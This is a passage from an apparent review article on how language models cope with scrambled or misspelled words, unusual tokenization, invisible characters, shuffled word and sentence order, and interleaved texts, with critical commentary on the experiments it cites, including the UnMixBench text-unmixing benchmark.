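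Part of this result follows from the design. The model attends only to earlier words, so the words after the target cannot affect the target's hidden state, and removing them could not have changed the score. A model may still use those words later, when it reaches the end of the sentence or answers a question about it, but the score would not measure this. The choice of long words also matters. With a quarter of its inner letters shuffled, a twelve-letter word has two or three letters out of place, and hardly any other English word would fit. Context is much more useful for distinguishing "form" from "from", which the experiment excluded.

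The score is also hard to interpret because the hidden states of unrelated words can be somewhat similar, and Wei and colleagues give no score for two unrelated words in the same sentence. Without that baseline, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model half-recovered the word or that it didn't recover it at all.

They tried to validate the score by checking, for pairs of versions of the same word, whether the version with the lower score also changed the model's predicted continuation more. Agreement approached 100% as the difference in scrambling between the two versions approached its maximum. But at the maximum, one version is the clean word, which has a score of about 1 and by definition leaves the continuation unchanged, so agreement is almost guaranteed. Comparisons between two scrambled versions are more informative, though more scrambling could lower the score and change the continuation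 independently.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much attention the last piece of a word gives to all the pieces of that word, including itself, summed over the heads in each layer. This total rose with the amount of scrambling in every layer of all three models, and in the 3-billion-parameter model the pattern stayed the same without any context. Certain heads stood out at every level of scrambling, including three in the last layer of the smallest model. The researchers call them form-sensitive heads and argue that they are mainly responsible for reading the letters.

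Some of the rise could come from the number of pieces in a scrambled word. A clean target word is a single token, so its total includes only the attention that token gives to itself. A scrambled word is split into several pieces, so its total has more terms and will tend to be higher regardless of what the heads are doing, unless the measurement corrects for the number of pieces. The researchers also did not switch off the heads to see whether recovery failed. In the largest model, attention to the word's own pieces rose sharply in the final layers while the recovery score levelled off and then dipped, so the two don't always rise together.

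### Reading words from single letters

Most damage breaks up a word's usual token, so however much a model uses context, it also needs to be able to assemble words from separate letters. Qwen3-30B can do this. It still solved 91.4% of clean arithmetic problems when Zhuo and colleagues made every character its own token. Llama-3.1-70B lost a little more accuracy, falling from 93.6% to 88.3%. Small models lost much more, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%.

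The researchers also cut each word at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e". Recovering the word from these pieces could be harder, since the model has to know which letters each piece contains. Qwen3-30B still solved 93.5% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 93.2%. The models didn't mention the unusual segmentation or try to repair it in their written answers, so they must combine the pieces during their internal computation. In the single-character test, only one-letter words kept their usual token, so the models could not have relied on a few intact neighbouring words.

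Models had much more trouble when noise and letters shared a token. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letters next to it, and the anomaly disappeared when they forced it to keep every character separate. This is good evidence that the merging was the cause, because the visible text stayed the same and only the tokens changed. A model can apparently join separate letters into a word quite well, but it struggles when the tokenizer has merged them with other characters.

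### Rewriting the text before answering

Models often write out a clean copy of a damaged problem before they solve it. Zhuo and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-30B with thinking mode off, using problems that had one invisible character after each visible one. The same model classified its answers, 22.4% of which contained a correct copy of the problem, 44.9% a faulty copy and 32.7% no copy. It solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied wrongly and 33% of those it had not copied.

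Zhuo and colleagues report that the model succeeded in 49.6% of the cases where it tried to rewrite the text, counting both correct and faulty copies, and in 33% of the cases where it didn't. This is only a correlation, because the model chose when to rewrite and may have done so more often on problems that were easier to read. A correct copy also shows that the model could read the text, so its success in those cases is unsurprising. When the copy was faulty, the model answered correctly slightly less often than when it made no copy.

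The researchers then told the model that the text contained many invisible, meaningless characters and asked it to remove them before answering. Its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. A single worked example of the clean-up raised it to 78.8%. (The paper's main text reports the gain as a thinking-mode result, from 57.5% to 72.8% and 78.8%, but the breakdown of answers outside thinking mode matches the lower figures.) The share of correct copies rose from 22.4% to 82.2% with the instruction and to 87.5% with the example. Neither prompt helped much against heavier noise. With three invisible characters after each visible one, the model solved 2.6% of the problems without help and 8.5% with the example.

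The prompt both asked for a clean copy and told the model what the noise was. Results from Llama-3.1-70B help to separate the two effects. Given the same instruction, it still produced no copy in 73.3% of its answers. It solved 13% of the problems in those answers, compared with 10% in answers without a copy when it had no instruction. Being told about the noise evidently did little without the rewriting. With the worked example, Llama attempted a copy every time, and its overall accuracy rose to 50.8%. The comparison is imperfect, because the answers without a copy may have been to the problems that were hardest for Llama to read.

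Qwen3-30B usually rewrites text with scrambled words or typos without being asked, so the researchers also tested it on such text with an instruction not to rewrite. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Damage | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled, 30% of words | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Scrambled, 50% | 60.5 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Scrambled, 70% | 51.3 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
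| Scrambled, 100% | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Typos, 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Typos, 50% | 29.5 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Typos, 70% | 12.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Typos, 100% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

On moderately scrambled text, the ban on rewriting lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. This supports a modest causal role for rewriting, since the model still solved 68.8% of the problems with 30% of the words scrambled. Zhuo and colleagues don't report how often the model obeyed the ban. When every eligible word was scrambled, both instructions lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Rewriting did not help with typos, and at the higher typo rates the model did slightly better when told not to rewrite. If the letters needed to identify a word are missing, rewriting the word only commits the model to a guess.

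Zhuo and colleagues noticed that the copies contain whole words. After reading "t", "h" and "e" separated by noise, the model writes "the" as one token, even if the worked example spells its words out one character at a time. They infer that the model has already identified each word internally before writing it, and that the copy helps with the meaning of the whole problem. This seems right for single words, but rewriting can also help the model identify later words, because each clean word it writes becomes context for the next. A correct copy may therefore depend on both letters and context.

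*Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompting method that makes correction a separate first step. A model corrects the question with the help of pairs of damaged and clean examples, then answers it using a second prompt, which the method has also optimised automatically. On six sets of arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 84.3% on clean text and 77.5% when the questions contained scrambled or changed letters. The method raised the lower figure to 82.2%. The paper also tested homophones, such as "bee" in place of "be", where the wrong word is correctly spelled and only the context reveals the error. On these, the method raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.7%.

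Correction does not account for the whole gain. The second prompt contributes to it, and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which has no correction step, already reached 80.2% on the damaged letters and 79.0% on the homophones.

### Rotary encoding as an explanation

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding explains why models tolerate scrambling. If so, a model can identify a word from its set of letters without first restoring their order. This is a hypothesis, because they did not change any model's position encoding to see whether its tolerance changed. Their results also show that rotary encoding cannot be the whole explanation. All the Qwen3 models use it, yet their accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 71.6% when every eligible word was scrambled. The difference between the largest and smallest models must have another cause, perhaps how much each has learned about spelling. Reading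 scrambled words may require an encoding that keeps neighbours together, but many schemes other than rotary encoding would also do this.

Zhuo and colleagues propose that models handle invisible characters by learning to attend to the real letters and ignore the noise. They found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that attend mostly to the visible characters. The hidden states also drifted further from those for clean text as the input got longer, which would not happen if the model followed a fixed rule such as "skip every second character". Like Wei and colleagues, they observed these patterns but did not test what the heads do.

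### How people read scrambled words

Much of the interest in scrambled words goes back to a text that circulated online in September 2003. It claimed that research at Cambridge University had found that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis, a psychologist at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. The idea seems to come from Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, which found that jumbling the middle letters had little effect on skilled readers' understanding.

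Davis showed that the claim is false as a general rule by jumbling three news sentences in the way it describes. Most people can work out "a plocie cehckipont", but "magltheuansr" (manslaughter) is much harder. He points out that the original text was easy because its short grammatical words were intact, many of the changes swapped adjacent letters, and the sentences were fairly predictable. So readers had help from the context as well as from the letters.

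*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) measured how much transposed letters slow human readers. Thirty students read eighty sentences while their eye movements were recorded. In the altered sentences, every content word longer than four letters had letters transposed. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell by 11% to 227 when the swap was inside the word ("probelm"), by 26% to 189 when it was at the end ("problme") and by 36% to 163 when it was at the beginning ("rpoblem"). They answered comprehension questions accurately, though half said there were a few words they hadn't understood.

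Replacing letters makes words far harder for people to read than reordering them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time tripled when letters of a different shape replaced those inside the words ("prkylem") and quadrupled when they replaced those at the beginning ("fyoblem"). They conclude that the specific letters of a word are critical and that readers cannot rely on context alone. Typos also hurt the language models tested by Zhuo and colleagues much more than scrambling did.

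The size of the effects is harder to compare, because Rayner and colleagues made small changes to each word and mainly measured reading speed, while Zhuo and colleagues shuffled all the letters, including the first and last, and measured correct answers. Most people would struggle to read a passage shuffled this way, yet DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of such problems. It may also have taken longer, by writing more before it answered, but Zhuo and colleagues do not report the length of its answers.

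Wei and colleagues think people shift towards context when a word is badly damaged, whereas models keep relying on its letters. They did not test people, and their account of human reading is open to question. They write that people recognise words mainly by overall shape and cite Kevin Larson, a reading researcher at Microsoft, but Larson argues the opposite in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*. He reasons that jumbling a word breaks up its pattern of tall letters and letters with tails, so shape cannot matter much if people can still read it. He describes a consensus among psychologists that readers identify the letters of a word in parallel.

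Context does not always help people with scrambled words either. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, put people in a simulated car and asked whether each road sign showed a real word. People found it harder to reject "Hihgway", which has two letters of "Highway" swapped, than "Hifpway", which has two replaced. The difference was about the same for words unrelated to driving, such as "garden". But a driving scene is a much weaker clue than a sentence, and Davis expects context to help people read jumbled text as it helps them understand speech in a noisy room.

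## How much do spacing and word order matter?

Adding spaces to a text, changing its capitals or shuffling its words doesn't misspell anything, and models often give the same answers as before. This is sometimes because the model can cope with the damage, and sometimes because the question never depended on how the words were arranged.

### Spaces, line breaks and capitals

A double space or stray capital that a person would hardly notice can change the tokens a model receives. Many tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token, so "doctor" after a space and "doctor" at the start of a line are separate vocabulary entries with separate embeddings. Replacing the space with a line break can switch one for the other. "Doctor" and "doctor" also often have their own entries, while the rarer "dOCTOR" is split into several tokens. During training, the model has to learn that all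 these versions mean much the same thing.

Some models convert all text to lower case, so random capitals cannot affect them. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers built on RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals, and on versions of BERT and ALBERT that do not.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests the effect of retokenization, which changes the tokens but not the visible text. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%, though the losses varied widely between languages. Further training on text tokenized in many different ways reduced the losses, and training on English alone also helped in other languages.

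Ordinary training already provides some of this tolerance. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models from the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families on text split into single characters. Models trained only to predict text could not continue it coherently. They could after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies. A stray space usually changes only a token or two, so it should do much less harm than splitting the whole text into characters.

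Case can also be part of the task. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the software company Chroma, asked models to copy texts such as a long run of "golden" with a single "Golden" in it. All the models got worse at copying as the text grew. But the tests also used word pairs that differ by more than a capital letter, such as "orange" and "run", so the decline is probably due to length rather than case.

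### When the words give away their order

If we shuffle "The chef chopped the onion" into "onion the chopped chef the", a reader can still tell that the topic is cooking and who chopped what, because an onion can't chop a chef. But shuffling "The doctor thanked the nurse" can produce "The nurse thanked the doctor", which is also grammatical but swaps the two people's roles. This doesn't change the answer to a question about the topic, but it does change the answer to a question about who thanked whom, and no reader could recover the original answer from the new sentence.

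Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell whether a noun was the subject or the object of a verb. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. For typical sentences, the probes succeeded from BERT's first layer onwards, because the nouns alone were enough to identify their roles. For sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", they succeeded only in the later layers, after the model had combined the nouns with their context. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

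The researchers then moved the words of each sentence by at most two places. The probes still did well on typical sentences but fell close to chance on the others. Moving words two places is enough to turn "The chef chopped the onion" into "The chopped onion chef the", where the onion comes before the chef. In many of these sentences, the order no longer indicated who did what, so the failure doesn't show that BERT ignores order.

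### Order in near and distant text

The effect of shuffling also depends on how far the shuffled text is from the word being predicted. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured this in an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained the model on ordered text and shuffled its context only during testing. Shuffling a 20-token stretch raised the NLL considerably if it was within the last 20 tokens, and far less if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back hardly changed the NLL. Replacing those distant words with unrelated text did raise it, so the model was using the words but not their order.

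*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that transformers, like LSTMs, are largely insensitive to distant word order, also without retraining. Shuffling the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage had minimal effect on the model's predictions more than 50 tokens after the shuffled part. An LSTM might lose distant order because its summary has limited room, but a transformer can attend to every earlier token directly.

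These experiments show what a model trained on normal text does with shuffled text. They don't show how much a model could learn from shuffled text if it had practised on it. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured this using the idea of usable information. A context may contain information that no practical model can extract. Their example is a hashed password, a string computed from the password in a way that is very hard to reverse. In principle the string identifies the password, since one could try every possibility, but it doesn't help a language model predict it. Usable information counts only what some model in a chosen class $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

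$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_1(Y)\right] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_2(Y \mid X)\right]$$

$Y$ is the next word, $X$ is the context, and "inf" is the lowest value any model in the class can reach. In practice, researchers train one model without the context and another with it, and the usable information is the difference between their NLLs.

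O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model with GPT-2's architecture for each kind of damage, using about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model received 512 damaged tokens followed by up to 512 clean ones, and they measured its NLL on the clean part. The share of usable information that the damage removed is

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

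where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the NLL when the earlier 512 tokens are intact and $L_{\text{none}}$ is the NLL without them. If the NLL were 3.00 without the earlier text, 2.96 with it and 2.97 with a shuffled version, shuffling would have removed a quarter of the usable information.

The table gives this share for the first 256 clean tokens and for the next 256, which are further from the damage.

| Change to the earlier text | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
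|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into groups of three words, shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Changing the order of sentences did little damage, but mixing words from different sentences did much more, even far from the words being predicted. Shuffling words within sentences caused a loss of under 15% at both distances according to the paper's abstract, but 55% at the farther distance according to its results section.

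A loss of 84% is compatible with Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that the order of distant words hardly matters, because the percentages are shares of a small benefit. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, the exponential of NLL, by only about 4%, or about 0.04 in NLL. Losing 84% of that would raise the NLL by about 0.03. The order of distant words can therefore account for much of what distant text contributes while having little effect on the model's predictions overall.

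Retraining helped most when the experimenters deleted words instead of shuffling them. Models trained on text containing only nouns lost just 20% of the usable information at the nearer distance. A model trained on normal text, and not on such deletions, did much worse. Much of its loss must have come from the unfamiliar form of the text, since the information was still there. Shuffling groups of three words within sentences did fairly little harm with or without retraining.

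### Classifiers that keep their answers

Around the same time, Pham and colleagues found that classifiers often gave the same answer after every word of a sentence had changed places. They fine-tuned the classifiers on ordered text, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each test example. They used only examples that a classifier had answered correctly before the shuffling, with equal numbers of each of the two possible answers. A score of 100% therefore means that shuffling changed none of the answers, while guessing would score 50%.

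| Task | What the classifier decides | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does a text imply a given sentence? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

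Pham and colleagues conclude that, apart from CoLA, these tasks mostly don't require word order. The RTE score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing. An unchanged answer is usually right on SST-2, because "thrilling" is praise wherever it stands, but it can be a mistake on QQP. Swapping two nouns turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which no longer means the same thing as a normal question about marijuana and cancer.

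On CoLA, a score near 50% is a success. The classifiers correctly called most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, but the scoring still used the original sentences' labels.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on MNLI, which has the same three possible answers as XNLI. They made 100 shuffled versions of each example, with no word left in its original place. When RoBERTa had answered the ordered example correctly, it also answered an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. It answered at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of the examples, but this is weak evidence because random guessing would almost certainly get at least one of the 100 right.

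The researchers also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled examples. One got 58.1% right and the other 37.8%. The comparison favours the model, because the sample included only examples that RoBERTa had answered correctly.

RoBERTa could learn to treat shuffled sentences differently from ordered ones. The researchers retrained it to spread its probability evenly over the three possible answers whenever the words were out of order. The share of MNLI examples for which it answered at least one shuffled version correctly then fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while its accuracy on ordered text stayed at about 90%. So the network could detect shuffling, but its original training had not pushed it to change its answers in response.

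Another possibility is that models work out the likely original order from the words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested whether this is feasible by discarding the word order of each test sentence in GLUE, the benchmark that includes the tasks in the table, and using GPT-2 to search for a probable arrangement. BERT classifiers trained on ordered text then scored almost as well on the rearranged sentences as on the originals, except on CoLA. This shows that the words usually contain enough information to rebuild the order, but not that a classifier does so internally.

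### Shuffled sentences and chapters

More recent experiments have rearranged whole sentences. *Context Rot* tested whether models could find one sentence in a long document and answer a question about it. The document contained either coherent essays or the same essays with their sentences shuffled. All 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, did better on average with the shuffled version, though none had any special training on shuffled documents. Hong and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the target sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent document and so should stand out more there.

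The researchers do not explain the result. Coherent text may draw more of the models' attention. In the same report, other sentences that resembled the answer lowered accuracy. The result doesn't mean that the models understood shuffled text better, since the answer was in a single intact sentence and the order of the others didn't matter to the question.

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, asked questions where order should matter more. They gave seven models from 2025 forty novels, some with the chapters shuffled, again without retraining. The models had to summarize the plot, give the last known location of every character and estimate how much time passes in the story. The questions covered the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the chapters, or the whole novel. Shuffling lowered the scores for summaries and locations when the question covered a shorter part of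 the novel, but had no consistent effect on the time estimates. The time result makes sense, because the time covered by each chapter adds up to the same total in any order.

It is less clear why the other scores fell. A model summarizing the first quarter of a shuffled novel may have to find the right chapters first, and it could fail at this even if it can follow a story told out of order. A character's last known location depends directly on order, but the models scored only 0 to 0.27 out of 1 on this task even with normal novels, so shuffling could not lower their scores much. Hamilton and colleagues also had no correct answers to score against, and instead compared each model's answer about the whole novel with the same model's answers about separate chapters.

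### Which tasks can detect a loss of order?

A task can reveal a loss of word order only if putting the same words in a different order would change the correct answer, and if the words themselves don't make one order much more likely than the other. PAWS meets both conditions. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and many pairs share nearly all their words, as in "the train from Paris to Lyon" and "the train from Lyon to Paris".

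Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch, including one without any position encoding. This version cannot distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order. After fine-tuning, it scored 57.2% on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, compared with 94.5% for the normal model. On QQP, which tests the same ability, it scored 87.8%, compared with 91.3%. Even a model with no pretraining reached 81.5% on QQP, so a high score there is very weak evidence that a model uses word order.

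They also trained a version that kept its position encoding but saw only shuffled sentences during pretraining. After fine-tuning on ordered text, it scored 89.7% on PAWS and averaged only 3.3 points below the normal model. It did this well partly because it could learn about word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy fell noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI.

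Pretraining on shuffled text did not remove every trace of word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the words were shuffled before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's hidden states could identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for the normal model and about 50% for the one without position encoding.

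Ravishankar and colleagues then tried the same models on harder tasks. On two of them, the shuffled model scored only 1.75 points below the normal one on average. On a second group, which included the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas, the gap was 8.1 points. One of the puzzles is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a model has to know that Sid did the explaining, and it can only tell this from the word order because either name could fit either role.

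Two of the tasks with the largest gaps were WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles, and ReCoRD, a reading test. Both had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from associations between words. Some of the remaining puzzles still contain such clues, which may be why the shuffled models did better than chance.

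## Can a model follow one text when another is interleaved with it?

Models can often answer a question about one of two interleaved texts when the texts alternate in whole passages. They make more mistakes when the lines of several problems alternate, and many more when they have to separate texts that alternate every few words.

### Answering, labelling and writing out

The mixture "The My doctor neighbour moved painted to his Paris kitchen in last May week" contains two seven-word sentences. An experimenter could ask a model where the doctor moved, ask it to label each word with the sentence it came from, or ask it to write out both.

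Answering the question is the easiest of these tasks, because "Paris" is the only place in the mixture. A model can answer without assigning "in" to the doctor's sentence or the neighbour's. To label the words, it has to make fourteen such assignments. To write out the sentences, it has to make the same assignments and also copy every word without dropping, repeating or changing any. A model that writes out the sentences badly may therefore still be able to group the words correctly, and may well be able to say where the doctor went.

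A correct answer doesn't show that the model separated the sentences, either. The question would be a better test if the neighbour had flown to Lisbon, because the model would then have to connect the right person with the right city.

### The unmixing task

*Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests both labelling the words and writing out the texts. The model receives a mixed sequence of words and the number of texts in it, but no speaker names, times or page layout. It must return the original texts, using every word exactly once and keeping the words of each text in order.

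In their example, the input is "the the volcano erupts chef cooks" and the number of texts is two. The answer is "the volcano erupts" and "the chef cooks", or the labels 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. Word order rules out some wrong answers, such as "the chef erupts", because "erupts" comes before "chef" in the mixture. The two copies of "the" are interchangeable, so the labels 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 give the same two sentences.

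The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the length of the mixture. If there are two texts and $T$ words, each word can have either label, which makes $2^T$ labellings. Two of these leave one text empty. The others form pairs that differ only in which text has the number 1, so the number of divisions is

$$\frac{2^T - 2}{2} = 2^{T-1} - 1 .$$

This gives 31 divisions for the six-word example, 32,767 for 16 words, and about nine quintillion for 64 words, the length of the longest mixtures in the tests.

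UnMixBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, contains five kinds of mixture. The most controlled kind takes the first eight words of each of two, three or four passages from MultiNLI, the dataset behind the MNLI task, and mixes them to a chosen degree. Two others merge the words of two or three speakers in recorded meetings, from the AMI and ICSI collections, in the order they were spoken. The fourth uses ReadingBank, a set of documents whose columns and blocks become mixed when a program reads straight across the page. The last imitates several computer processes writing Wikipedia text into one stream.

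### Scoring a separation

The main score is an error rate. Each text the model returns is compared with an original by counting the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The order in which the model lists the texts doesn't matter, so the score uses the pairing that gives the lowest total:

$$\text{error rate} = \min_{\pi} \frac{\sum_k d\left(\hat{y}_k,\, y_{\pi(k)}\right)}{\sum_k |y_k|}$$

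Here $\hat{y}_k$ is a returned text, $y_{\pi(k)}$ is the original paired with it, $d$ is the number of edits, and the denominator is the total number of words in the originals. Suppose a model returns "the volcano erupts cooks" and "the chef". Correcting them takes one deletion and one insertion, so the error rate is 2/6, or 0.33, although only one word is misplaced. An empty answer scores 1, and a model that adds enough words can score above 1.

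Ownership accuracy is the share of words with the right label, here 5/6. Labels are matched to texts in whichever way gives the highest score, so for two texts of eight words each, random labels would be right for about 60% of the words on average, rather than 50%.

Evidence preservation measures copying. An example passes only if the returned texts together contain each word exactly as many times as the input does. A score of 68% means that 32% of the examples failed, though these may have lost or gained only a word or two.

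### Labelling is easier than writing out

He and colleagues propose Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing (EPOR), in which the model writes only the labels and an ordinary program collects the words. The program also blocks any label that would make it impossible to give every text at least one word. Evidence preservation is always 100% with EPOR, even if the labels are wrong.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 10,000 mixtures made from a different dataset, SNLI. For comparison, they trained the same model to write out the separated texts, and to copy the mixture in its original order with a marker wherever the source changes. They prompted larger models, without fine-tuning, to write out the texts. The table gives error rates, with evidence preservation on MultiNLI in the last column.

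| System | MultiNLI | AMI | ICSI | ReadingBank | Wikipedia streams | Evidence preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B model, labels only (EPOR) | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.647 | 100% |
| Trained 4B model, copy with markers | 0.427 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.686 | 0.645 | 40% |
| Trained 4B model, separated texts | 0.670 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.842 | 0.731 | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.384 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.617 | 68% |
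| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.542 | 0.655 | 0.649 | 0.598 | 0.767 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.634 | 0.807 | 81% |

On MultiNLI, the 4B model made far more errors when it had to write out the texts than when it only labelled the words. About 30% of its written answers were not in the required format, and He and colleagues scored these as empty. The error rate of the remaining answers was 0.527. When the model copied the words in their mixed order instead, the gap shrank by about four fifths. Most of the trouble with writing out the texts thus seems to come from formatting and reordering, and much less from deciding which words belong together. The evidence is slightly indirect, because the researchers trained the model separately for each kind of output.

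The trained 4B model and Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, did about equally well on MultiNLI, with error rates of 0.376 and 0.384. On the other four kinds of mixture, Qwen3.8-Max made fewer errors. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on the task and didn't have to copy any words. The large models ran with extended reasoning switched off. With it on, they could have drafted a division and revised it if a sentence made no sense, so these scores may underestimate what they can do.

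Copying text exactly and separating it correctly are different skills. On the AMI meetings, Qwen3.8-Max kept every word in only 23% of the examples, but its error rate was lower than EPOR's.

None of the systems separated the meetings well. In another test, where the texts had unequal lengths, random divisions had error rates of 0.70 to 0.78. If random divisions of the meetings would have similar error rates, a rate of about 0.6 is only modestly better than guessing. Without training, the 4B model was also close to guessing on MultiNLI, labelling 53% of the words correctly, compared with 75% after training.

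Ambiguity explains few of the errors on MultiNLI. GPT-5.6 Sol and then a human reviewer checked 120 of the mixtures for other sensible divisions, and the reviewer found them in only two mixtures. But the reviewer could see the correct division, which makes it easier to dismiss alternatives. Nobody measured how well people separate these mixtures unaided.

The search often kept a better division than the one the trained model chose. When it kept 32 candidates, the model's choice had an average error rate of 0.374, while the best candidate, identified using the correct answers, averaged 0.203. So the model's errors came partly from ranking a worse division above a better one.

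### Alternation and similarity

He and colleagues found that a mixture doesn't always get harder to separate as the source changes more often. They measured mixing on a scale from 0, where each text stays in one piece, to 1, where the source changes at every word. For two texts of eight words, the trained model's error rate was 0.053 at 0, rose to 0.249 at 0.4 and fell to 0.094 at 1.

The number of possible patterns helps explain this. Sixteen words have 15 gaps between them, so if the source changes only once, the change could be in any of 15 places. A mixing level of 0.4 means about seven changes, and there are 6,435 ways to place seven changes in 15 gaps. If the source changes in every gap, only one pattern is possible, and the labels must run 1, 2, 1, 2 to the end. The model isn't told how many changes there are, but it can detect strict alternation from the first few words and continue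 the pattern.

A low error rate on strictly alternating text is weak evidence of reading, because anyone who notices the pattern can separate the texts by taking every second word. This works on the sentence about the doctor and the neighbour, and would work even in a language the reader doesn't know. It doesn't work with more than two texts, because a word that doesn't come from the same text as the last one could come from any of the others. At the highest mixing level, the error rate was 0.448 for three texts and 0.634 for four. The four-text mixtures were also longer (32 words instead of 24), so the extra text may not account for the whole increase.

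Similar texts were harder to separate. He and colleagues measured similarity by turning each text into a vector with a small language model and comparing the vectors. Between the least and the most similar groups, ownership accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.7% and the error rate rose by 0.052. They matched the groups for length, number of texts and mixing level, but the texts could still have differed in other ways, so they don't claim that similarity caused the difference. If it did, the likely reason is that a word such as "patient" could fit either of two texts about hospitals, but only one if the other text is about a football match.

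### The use of earlier labels

When the EPOR model labels a word, its context contains the whole mixture and the labels it has already written. The labels show which words it has grouped together so far. When it reaches "cooks", for example, it can look back and find that "chef" has the label 2.

He and colleagues tested how much this record matters by removing it. They trained another version of the model that always saw a fixed pattern, such as 1, 2, 1, 2, in place of its earlier labels. Its error rate on MultiNLI was 0.449, compared with 0.376 for the normal version, and its ownership accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 74.6%. The earlier labels therefore helped, but the model kept most of its accuracy when it had only the mixture.

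A second experiment changed the labels only during testing, without retraining the model. Changing a quarter of the eligible labels raised the error rate from 0.373 to 0.476, and changing all of them raised it to 0.594. The fixed pattern raised it to 0.913, far higher than when the model had trained with that pattern.

The two experiments give different results because false labels mislead a model that has learned to rely on its earlier labels, whereas a model that has never had useful labels learns to do without them. The first experiment better measures how much information the labels add. Neither experiment shows how the model keeps track of the texts internally, and He and colleagues describe the second as evidence of sensitivity to the labels, not of a particular memory mechanism.

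### Mixing whole passages

UnMixBench contains no questions about what the texts say. To test whether models can still use one text when another interrupts it, researchers have mixed larger pieces of text and asked questions about them.

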